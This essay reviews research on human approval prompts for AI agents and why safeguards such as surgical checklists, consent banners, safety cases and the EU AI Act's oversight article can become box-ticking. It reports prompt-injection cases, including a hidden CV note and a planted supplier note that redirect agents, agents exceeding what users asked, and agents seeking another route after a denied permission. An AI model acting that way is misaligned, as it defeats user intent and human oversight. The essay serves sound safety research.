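Anthropic published the study to justify a change to its own product. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It also reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, so it had a commercial reason to show that human approval works badly. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little at stake and less reason to read the prompt than a developer who could lose a month's work.

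Some developers evidently do read the actions they are asked to approve. For its earlier article, Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so people caught at least some of them in time. Auto mode missed 17% of them. Anthropic wrote that for someone who approves every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression", and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

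Auto mode's 89% also applies only to clearly dangerous commands. Many real mistakes are harder to judge, such as when a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports a test that included prompt injections and tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. Claude Code's check missed 13 of the 24 actions it should have stopped and blocked 19 of the 52 it should have allowed. The checks in Codex and Qwen Code missed larger shares of the actions they should have stopped. The test did not include human reviewers, who might have found these cases difficult too.

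Willison, who proposed the dual model pattern, agrees with Anthropic that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them act safely. He also points out that auto mode would have let 11% of the planted commands through.

Anthropic's second comparison, from real use, is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, and the safety system may flag different kinds of session in each, so the gap does not show what would happen if the same person switched.

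Other researchers have nevertheless found similar behaviour. Practitioners quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when in a hurry. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a study of 16 users of AI agents. Only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

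Many people switch the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. Almost half of command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of these rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people have left on.

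*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched prompts off by turning on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains.

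### Studies in which people refused more often

People did better in two smaller experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

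*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Participants who saw a conventional prompt with a short description refused 45% of the forbidden requests. Groups that saw more information refused more.

| Study | What the prompt showed | Requests that people should have refused | Share they refused |
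|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A command | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | A plain-language description | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Exact details, the user's restriction and a full log | 6 of 12 | 67.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

One likely reason for the gap is how common the bad requests were. People will look for another suspicious request if they have already seen two, but after approving forty harmless commands they have learned that reading them is a waste of time. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, and they call for experiments that vary how often violations occur. We can't confirm this explanation from the table, because the studies also differed in their participants, tasks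 and wording. Yan's sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to develop.

Yan's results for individual actions suggest that people also respond to what is at stake. Among participants asked to approve each action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. Allowing the call may not be a mistake, since many travellers would welcome it.

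### Plans and single actions

Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A plan usually comes before the work starts and describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. A permission prompt interrupts the work and often consists of one line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that this kind of raw command is the most common type of approval prompt in products and also gives people the least information. The contrast suggests that people are willing to disagree with an agent when they understand the question and care about the answer.

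A high rejection rate for plans does not show that users catch the dangerous ones. A developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different tool or have thought of a better idea. Suppose 39 of every 100 plans need such a change and one other contains a dangerous step. Users could reject those 39 and still approve the dangerous one. The low rejection rate for single actions is also hard to interpret. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, refusing 3% would be far more than enough, provided that people refused the right ones. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in permission prompts but no dangerous steps in plans, so its data cannot show which kind of review protects people better.

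*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that plans would do well. It reports three studies of how people find errors in the work of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Besides its approval prompts, Magentic-UI lets users edit the plan and lists each step it takes. In the first study, participants used it to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it instead, and only three participants noticed.

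In the second study, participants judged whether the agent's finished answers were right. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's process, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the two sets of tasks differed. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process seemed reasonable. A plan also describes a process without detailing how the agent carried it out, so it could reassure people in the same way.

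The third study tested an improved display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the agent's steps. Participants who correctly spotted an error took 230 seconds on average with this display, compared with 271 with the ordinary one. But overall accuracy hardly changed (77% compared with 73%), and participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it (4.8 compared with 3.6 on a seven-point scale). These estimates are rough because the study had 12 participants, but they suggest that builders should not treat users' confidence as evidence that a review screen works.

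### Supervising an agent among deceptions

Dark patterns can mislead agents as well as people. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared two groups on websites containing 16 kinds of dark pattern. One group used the sites themselves, and the other supervised a web agent, OpenAI's Operator, by watching a recording of it. Supervisors could let the recording continue, pause it, or skip ahead to show that they disagreed with the agent.

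Tang and colleagues write that supervisors were less likely to be caught in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table of results shows this in only ten. Supervisors did worse in two tasks, and in the other four everyone avoided the trick, whether supervising or working alone. The largest improvement was with harmful default settings, such as a pre-ticked box, which 80% of supervisors avoided compared with 33% of people working alone. Each percentage seems to be based on only about ten people. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of supervision from the effect of the agent, which sometimes avoided a trick by accident.

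Supervisors often succeeded by stopping the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, so they didn't need to identify the trick. This approach is sensible, but it works only while someone is watching, and it also stops some harmless tasks. Supervisors also tended to look only where the agent was looking. Several focused on the product it had selected and missed manipulative claims about the others.

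However, participants almost always examined the agent's action when it stopped to ask for confirmation, for example before placing an order. These requests were infrequent and concerned money, which participants said they wanted to control themselves. Researchers were also observing the participants in a laboratory, which probably made them more careful.

An agent that an attacker has taken over is harder to supervise, because the person relies on the agent's own account of its work. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic jobs with such agents. In one job, a hidden note in a CV made the agent recommend the wrong candidate. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual. Of those who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% had. The figure was 20% for those who saw a reminder beside every reply, and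 25% for those who got an alert that interrupted their work when the agent's output was suspicious.

Interrupting people helped, but three-quarters of those who got an alert at the right moment still reported nothing unusual. Technical experts did no better than other participants. With only the general warning, 6.8% of the experts noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the others. Li and colleagues suggest this is because experts check the quality of an agent's output but trust the way it works.

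These results matter for approval prompts because a compromised agent may also describe its next action misleadingly. Hossain and colleagues therefore took the details in their prompts from a separate record of what the agent had done. For the same reason, the model that checks each action in Anthropic's auto mode receives the user's messages and the proposed command but not the agent's explanation, so a misleading explanation cannot affect its decision.

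### Does using agents erode the skills that oversight needs?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem will get worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". They say a good overseer needs to know the work, follow what the system is doing and think critically about it. People keep these abilities by doing the work themselves, so the abilities fade as agents take over more of it. The person is then least prepared in the rare case when the agent needs correcting. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.

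They also describe how poor oversight could lead to worse oversight. When developers train the next agent, they may treat people's approvals as a sign of success. Tired people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training would produce more such summaries, and later reviewers would find even less in them to make them stop and think.

The evidence they cite includes research on how users of automated systems lose skill and critical thinking, early brain recordings of people writing essays with language models, and programmers' accounts of feeling distant from code they have to review. It makes the argument plausible, but most of it does not come from following people who supervise agents over months or years. Lost skill also doesn't explain the failures in the experiments above, because a tester can't lose a professional skill within one session, and Li's technical experts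 presumably still had theirs. For now, inattention and misplaced trust seem to do more damage than lost skill. That could change once many developers have never written such commands themselves, because they may not recognise a dangerous one however carefully they read it.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people judge the results of a search engine, whereas with an agent they authorise actions in a plan already under way. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations would help, but say they would not prevent fatigue after hours of approvals, which depends on how employers organise the work.

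Many of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose are for employers, who could have overseers take compulsory breaks, share long tasks in shifts, and regularly do the work without AI. Others force people to think, for instance by having them record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues did not test these remedies on people supervising agents, and they cite early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

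They also recommend planting known errors to check whether an overseer is still paying attention. Anthropic's experiment planted one error for each tester, and 86% missed it. An employer could run the same test and give people who miss the error a break or more training, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance.

### Asking less often

Many builders try to make approval prompts more effective by showing fewer of them. Yan's experiment is one of the few to test whether people then judge the remaining prompts better. In one version of the simulated day, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. These participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than the 59.6% blocked by participants who decided on all 18 actions.

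In another version, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The average number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9, but the share of unrequested actions that people blocked also fell, to about 40%. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Setting the rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this explanation.

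These results do not rule out a benefit for people who face hundreds of prompts a day, since going from 18 prompts to about ten in a few minutes is a small relief. A sandbox, a closed-off area where an agent can work without asking, reduces prompts much more. Anthropic has reported that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, but that figure does not show whether people read the remaining 16% more carefully.

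Another approach is to choose better moments to ask. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model that estimates how long a user will take to check an agent's work, find a mistake, correct it and redo the later steps. It then schedules checks to minimise the expected total time. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time than when people checked only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the earlier checks. This is useful for ordinary mistakes, but minimising time is the wrong goal when an action is irreversible, because the user can't correct it afterwards by spending more time.

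Even when people won't read prompts, a builder can limit the harm of a careless click. In the design tested in *Options, Not Clicks*, "Always Allow" covered only a stated area, such as one folder. In the ordinary design used for comparison, the same click gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool.

### Showing more

The best evidence that the design of an approval prompt can improve people's decisions comes from Hossain and colleagues. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so even a careful person could not see from the prompt that anything was wrong.

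Hossain and colleagues gave each of four groups a different prompt. The group that saw a short description approved 55% of the forbidden requests. The group that saw the exact details of the action approved 43.3%. The third group also saw the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps, and approved 32.5%. The fourth group's prompt gave the same facts as the third's but also stated their consequence, that the agent was about to send the auditor an attachment containing raw invoice rows. This group approved 24.2%. The drop from 32.5% to 24.2% may be due to chance, but the overall drop from 55% is large.

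The typical decision took 33 seconds with the consequence statement, compared with 16 with the short description, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (85.8% compared with 91.7%). For someone who answers 100 prompts a day, the extra time would add up to almost half an hour. People would probably not keep that up for long, so a detailed prompt is practical only if the agent rarely needs to ask.

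The statement also did not help with the most complicated cases. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 forbidden requests with the statement and seven of 30 with the plain log.

### When a prompt protects someone

Approval prompts are most likely to help when they are rare. Builders can keep them rare by limiting what the agent can do, making actions reversible and leaving clear-cut cases to software. But Yan's results show that making prompts rare is not enough.

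The person also has to be able to recognise the harm from what is on the screen. Most people can see the risk in a public post about their travel plans, but few can tell whether a script is safe to run when they see only its name. If the danger comes from something the agent did ten steps earlier, the approval prompt has to show those steps or software has to track them.

Approval probably also works better when the person will bear the consequences and has time to think. A shop owner whose agent asks about once a week before paying a new supplier knows the suppliers, will lose the money if the payment is wrong, and can spare a minute to check. A contractor who has to approve 200 of an agent's commands a day in someone else's code has none of these advantages. Yet both agents use the same pattern, and both builders could truthfully say that a person approves every consequential action.

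A refusal also has to prevent the outcome the user refused. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way to reach their goal after a user denies permission. If a user refuses a deletion and the agent then proposes a script that deletes the same files, the second prompt may look safer than the first.

Even with the best prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, participants approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests, although half the prompts contained one and participants had no other work to do. If one wrong approval could destroy something irreplaceable, the builder therefore needs a backup, a restriction or an automated check that still works after the person has approved.

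The example entry for asking a person before an irreversible action listed Claude Code as a known use. Claude Code still falls back on manual approval when auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, but for most new sessions on individual and team plans, Anthropic no longer relies on a person to approve each action. A catalogue that cites Claude Code only as proof that the pattern recurs would leave out the most useful thing its developers learned from using the pattern.

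## When does a catalogue of safeguards turn into box-ticking?

Suppose a hospital group wants to buy an AI agent to manage its files and sends every supplier a questionnaire. One question is whether the agent asks a person to approve irreversible actions. An auditor checks the winning supplier's answer by telling the agent to delete a folder and seeing that a prompt appears. This five-minute audit would pass a system even if its users behaved like Anthropic's testers, only 13.6% of whom refused a planted dangerous command. The auditor has made no mistake, because the question was only about whether the agent asks for approval.

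### How a safeguard becomes a formality

An auditor can easily check that a safeguard exists, but finding out how well it protects people takes much more work. The auditor would have to repeat Anthropic's test with people like the hospital's staff, and the result would apply only to those users, those tasks and that version of the agent. A purchasing department with forty suppliers to assess will instead ask whether each system has the prompt.

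Suppliers notice what buyers check. One supplier might spend three months making deletions reversible, reducing the number of prompts and testing the remaining ones on users, while another adds a dialog box in an afternoon. Both can truthfully answer "yes" on the buyer's form, so the careful supplier has higher costs and the form doesn't show the extra work. The cheaper version may even be more pleasant to use, since a prompt that people can dismiss without reading doesn't delay them. A catalogue makes this worse if buyers start asking for patterns by name.

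An approval prompt also records who approved, so when the agent deletes the wrong folder, the log shows which employee clicked "allow". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash, because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over. Since the prompt protects the supplier and the employer from blame even when it fails to protect the files, they have less reason to find out whether the employee could have recognised the danger.

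All this can happen without anyone lying. But the argument rests on incentives, and people do not always follow them. Other fields have used written safeguards for long enough to show what happens. The safeguard that researchers have measured most thoroughly is a surgical checklist.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which an operating team goes through aloud at three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. The team confirms, for example, that it has the right patient, that the patient has had any antibiotics they need, and that nobody has left a sponge inside. Everyone also introduces themselves by name and role. The items are much shorter than patterns and don't discuss forces, but the checklist was likewise meant to help teams elsewhere benefit from what experts had written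 down.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reported the checklist's first trial, at eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Britain's National Health Service started a nationwide programme within weeks.

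The Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. Adoption was fast, with 37 hospitals starting in April 2010 alone. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before hospitals adopted the checklist with three months after, covering more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals. Deaths and complications hardly changed, even though province-wide reported use of the checklist never fell below 98% of operations after June 2010.

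Scotland introduced the checklist between 2008 and 2010 as part of a national patient safety programme. Nurses or doctors led the work in each hospital, staff received training, and teams from across the country met twice a year to compare methods. Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues examined 6.8 million hospital admissions with an operation in *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*. The share of these patients who died in hospital fell from 0.76% in 2000 to 0.46% in 2014. If the trend from before 2008 had continued, it would have been 0.72%.

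The table adds a randomised trial from Norway. A dagger marks changes that could easily be due to chance.

| Study | How hospitals introduced the checklist | Deaths | Patients or operations with complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight countries | Local leaders, training, feedback on weak points, visits from the researchers | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | Compulsory public reporting, with no required team training | 0.71% to 0.65%† | 3.86% to 3.82%† |
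| Haugen and colleagues, Norway | One surgical specialty at a time, in random order, with standard lectures | 1.6% to 1.0%† | 19.9% to 11.5% |
| Ramsay and colleagues, Scotland | National programme with local leaders and charts of use in each theatre | 0.76% to 0.46% | Not reported |

### Why did Ontario see so little benefit?

One explanation is that surgical teams in Ontario ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Lucian Leape, a specialist in patient safety, argued this in an editorial published with the study. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes his warning that, once a checklist is compulsory, "the person responsible for documentation will ensure that all boxes are ticked". Leape had no doubt that real compliance was far below 98%. In *When checklists work and when they don't*, the surgeon Atul Gawande, whose team helped to develop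 the checklist, compares the study to a drug trial in which nobody checks whether the patients took the drug.

Nobody watched the Ontario teams at work, but researchers elsewhere have compared hospital records with what happens in the operating theatre. In *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021) found that patients' notes at one hospital showed 100% compliance, while observers in the theatre recorded 3.5%. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) reports less bleak results from 294 operations at five British hospitals, where the checklist was compulsory and audits showed high compliance. Teams attempted the pause before the first cut in 87% of operations, but communicated all the required information in only 55% of those attempts. They attempted the final pause in only 9% of operations. Gawande writes that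 British teams followed critical elements in just 9% of cases. This seems to be the figure for the final pause, and if so, it makes the whole checklist look more neglected than it was.

Gawande also argued that the Ontario study covered too few deaths to detect a benefit, while Urbach and colleagues say that their sample was large enough. It was large enough to rule out anything like the near-halving of deaths in the first trial, but not to rule out a smaller benefit. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the checklist may have saved a worthwhile number of lives.

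Perhaps, then, the first trial overstated the checklist's benefit. Urbach and his co-authors reply to their critics in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). They observe that almost everyone blamed the way Ontario had introduced the checklist, and few considered that the checklist itself might not work. They point out that many of its items had been standard in North America for years, and that the claimed benefit was larger than the combined benefit of the individual steps. They add that before-and-after studies are notorious for overstating results. For instance, teams often skip the checklist in emergencies, so a study that counts only operations with a completed checklist leaves out many of the patients most likely to die.

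Some of the first trial's figures support this doubt. In the four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance. The researchers tracked six safety steps. At one of these hospitals, teams carried out all six for 94% of patients both before and after they adopted the checklist, yet complications there fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The six steps cannot explain that improvement. The new team briefings might explain it, but the researchers could not measure how often teams held them. People may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were in a study.

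The Norwegian trial is strong evidence that the checklist has an effect. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues describe introducing it to five surgical specialties at two hospitals in random order, using the specialties still waiting as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The second figure covers only operations in which the team completed all three parts, which favours the checklist for the reason just given. When the researchers counted every operation after the checklist was introduced, the reduction was still large, at 7.5 percentage points instead of 8.4.

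It is less clear how the checklist helped. *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019), a later analysis of one of the two hospitals, reports that surgical infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6% when teams used all three parts of the checklist. The share of patients who received antibiotics before the first cut rose from 54.5% to 63.1%. Giving timely antibiotics to about nine more patients in a hundred can hardly halve infections, so either other changes in care contributed or the comparison exaggerates the effect.

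The Scottish figures fit the view that careful introduction matters, but they can't establish it. Deaths among patients who had no operation did not fall over the same period, which makes a general improvement in Scottish hospitals a less likely explanation. However, the programme also included measures to prevent infections and blood clots, and surgeons may have changed their techniques. Deaths fell fastest between 2008 and 2010, while hospitals were still adopting the checklist. Ramsay and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot prove a cause, and they did not measure how well teams used the checklist. Gawande and Haynes co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on their first trial.

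Scotland trained people and succeeded, but most Ontario hospitals also did more than follow an order to use the checklist. Gawande describes Ontario's programme as having no team training or local adaptation, but 97 of the 101 hospitals reported some special intervention or educational programme, and nine wrote their own version of the checklist. The province did not require training or set a standard for it, so its quality probably varied a great deal.

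Both places also counted how often teams used the checklist. In Scotland, staff saw charts for their own operating theatre, and the programme's local leaders used differences between theatres to improve practice. In Ontario, each hospital sent the ministry a percentage to publish, often supplied by a nurse in the room. Admitting to a skipped checklist could therefore bring a team help in Scotland but only embarrassment in Ontario.

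The most likely explanation is that the checklist helps moderately when teams use it properly, that the first trial overstated this benefit, and that many Ontario teams used it badly. But the Ontario data would look the same if every team had used the checklist faithfully and it had achieved little. The province's only measure of use was reported compliance, which was near-perfect at most hospitals, so it can't settle which explanation is right. Similarly, if an approval prompt appears before 100% of deletions, an investigator can't tell from that figure whether people used the prompt badly or whether it does little even when used properly.

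### Consent banners

Surgeons want their patients to survive, but website owners who ask visitors for permission to track them lose money if the visitors say no.

Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Websites responded with consent banners, which many of them bought ready-made. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined 680 popular British websites that used the five most common banner products. Only 11.8% met minimal legal conditions, such as making it as easy to refuse as to accept. In an experiment reported in the same paper, removing the refuse button from a banner's first screen raised the share of people who consented by more than 20 percentage points. Leaving the button out is therefore more profitable for the site, and anyone who checks only that a site has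 a banner will not notice the omission.

Designers can justify such choices to themselves. In *Rationalizing Dark Patterns*, Nelissen and Funk (2022) asked 33 design students and professionals to imagine working for an agency and draw consent screens for three invented start-ups that wanted people's data. Some drew manipulative screens and justified them, even when this crossed their own ethical limits. Many knew little about how the law's principles applied to their drawings. The exercise can't show how often this happens in real companies. Participants may have been less scrupulous than usual because their screens couldn't harm real users, although they also had less reason to give in without a real manager to please.

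Enforcing the law did improve cookie banners. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. In January 2022 France's data protection authority announced that it had fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept, and Google then added a "reject all" button in Europe. An official could detect these faults by looking at the screen or counting clicks. The law also requires that people who click "accept" understand what they are accepting, which is much harder to establish.

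Agent suppliers gain less from a careless click than a website that sells advertising does, since few of them profit when a customer loses files. But they do profit when the agent finishes quickly, and a prompt that makes people stop and think slows it down.

### The aircraft with a safety case

An obvious remedy is to ask the builder for evidence that a safeguard works, not just that it exists. High-risk industries already do this through safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for the Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that had been flying for more than thirty years.

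On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably leaked and reached a very hot air duct. Modifications made decades earlier had put the fuel system and the duct dangerously close together. The best chance to notice this had been the safety case, completed about a year before the accident.

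The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the Nimrod safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Haddon-Cave found that everyone involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for so long, so the work became a "tickbox" exercise in documenting what they already believed. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards it identified "open", meaning they needed further work, and about 30% unclassified. It did not make this clear to the ministry when it handed the work over. According to the review, the ministry's project team then failed to assess the remaining hazards properly, and QinetiQ, acting as independent adviser, signed off work it had not adequately checked.

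Each of these organisations could cite another's involvement as a reason for confidence, since the manufacturer had a customer who would review its work and the customer had an expert adviser. As a result, the adviser's signature provided very little assurance, though it looked like an independent check.

We can't tell from one disaster how many safety cases have prevented accidents, because a prevented accident rarely leads to a public inquiry. But the disaster does show that requiring evidence can become box-ticking, just as requiring safeguards can, if reviewers check only that the evidence has arrived. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming the documents "risk cases", so that their writers would not start by assuming the system was safe, and keeping them short enough for people to read.

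### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act is the most prominent attempt to put human oversight into law. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used to screen job applicants, decide who gets credit or mark exams, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. It would cover an agent that reads CVs and rejects candidates, but usually not one that tidies an office drive.

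The article requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
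- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 also requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support.

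On paper this is much better than the hospital group's questionnaire, because the word "effectively" refers to performance and the article names automation bias, which few laws do. If anyone measured approval rates, a provider whose users approve nearly everything would find it hard to argue that people oversee its system effectively. But the article doesn't say how many errors an overseer should catch, and it doesn't require a test with users. Showing that overseers are "aware" of automation bias is harder than demonstrating a stop button, and a provider could offer a paragraph in the user manual and a slide in the training course as evidence. The technical experts in the experiment by Li and colleagues presumably knew that AI systems make mistakes, yet they did no better than the other participants.

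For most of the listed uses, providers also assess their own systems. Outside bodies have to examine some products and some biometric systems, but the developer of a recruitment agent can assess it internally, write the documentation and declare that it conforms. Regulators can ask for the documents later. This resembles the arrangement in Ontario, except that regulators can order changes and impose fines.

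Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. In 2023 the European Commission asked the two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act's requirements, including one on human oversight. Once the Commission has formally recognised such a standard, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The content of the standard therefore matters more in practice than the wording of Article 14. If the standard only lists features, such as a stop button and a warning about overreliance, a provider can comply without knowing whether oversight works. The standard can prevent this by requiring results from tests with representative users.

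The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025, and its work on oversight was still in draft that November. That month, the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the duties for the listed uses, originally due in August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The delay leaves time to develop tests of oversight with real users, which hardly existed when the Act passed. It also lets companies describe an untested approval step as human oversight for another year without having to meet Article 14.

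Some companies have begun to prepare by turning the law into their own lists. *RAI Guidelines* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2024) derives 22 guidelines for responsible AI from research papers and matches them to the AI Act and international standards. Each guideline states what a team should do but deliberately leaves out how. In interviews, 14 practitioners at a large technology company found the guidelines usable and said that they prompted reflection early in a project. The guidelines are useful for getting people in different jobs to discuss the same risks. But the study did not examine whether the resulting systems were any safer, and because the guidelines leave out the "how", a team can easily follow them with as little effort as possible.

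### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks rules of this kind can do harm even when officials apply them sincerely. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule an algorithm, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

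He first cites experiments and field studies suggesting that people are bad at the task these policies give them. They defer to wrong recommendations, overrule right ones, and sometimes introduce biases of their own, and neither explanations nor training reliably solves this. He then argues that a rule meant to restrain bad systems helps bring them into use, because the promise of oversight makes them acceptable. A government agency may want to use an algorithm that is too inaccurate or too controversial to be trusted alone, and the rule allows this as long as an official reviews each decision. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who approved the decision.

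Green wants agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify its use with evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and to submit that justification to public review. He does not propose letting the machine decide without an official.

One can accept most of Green's evidence and still deny that oversight has to fail. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that oversight can be effective if overseers have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own attention and conduct, and the right intentions. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, recommends designing institutions on the assumption that overseers are fallible, much as democracies limit officials' power by requiring them to give reasons and submit to review. The experiments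 on approval prompts give this view some support, since people refused more forbidden requests when the prompt showed them the consequences. Green could answer that such conditions are demanding and expensive to meet, and that a law requiring only "oversight" will usually produce a cheaper kind that doesn't meet them.

Another reply is that people in the loop do more than catch errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price describe nine roles for them in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). An official may be there to explain a decision, to treat the person affected with dignity, or to slow the process down. Someone refused a benefit may reasonably want a human to hear their case, even one who corrects the algorithm no more often than chance. This is a good defence of some of the policies Green criticises, but it does little to justify an approval prompt before an irreversible deletion,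 whose only purpose is to prevent a mistaken one.

What would happen without the rule also matters. Green's second step is strongest where the promise of oversight decides whether a system is adopted, as it might when a city council hesitates over software for the police. Many companies would deploy agents anyway. A badly enforced rule may at least get them to include a stop button they would otherwise leave out, but it may also discourage customers from asking further questions. Nobody seems to have measured which of these effects is larger.

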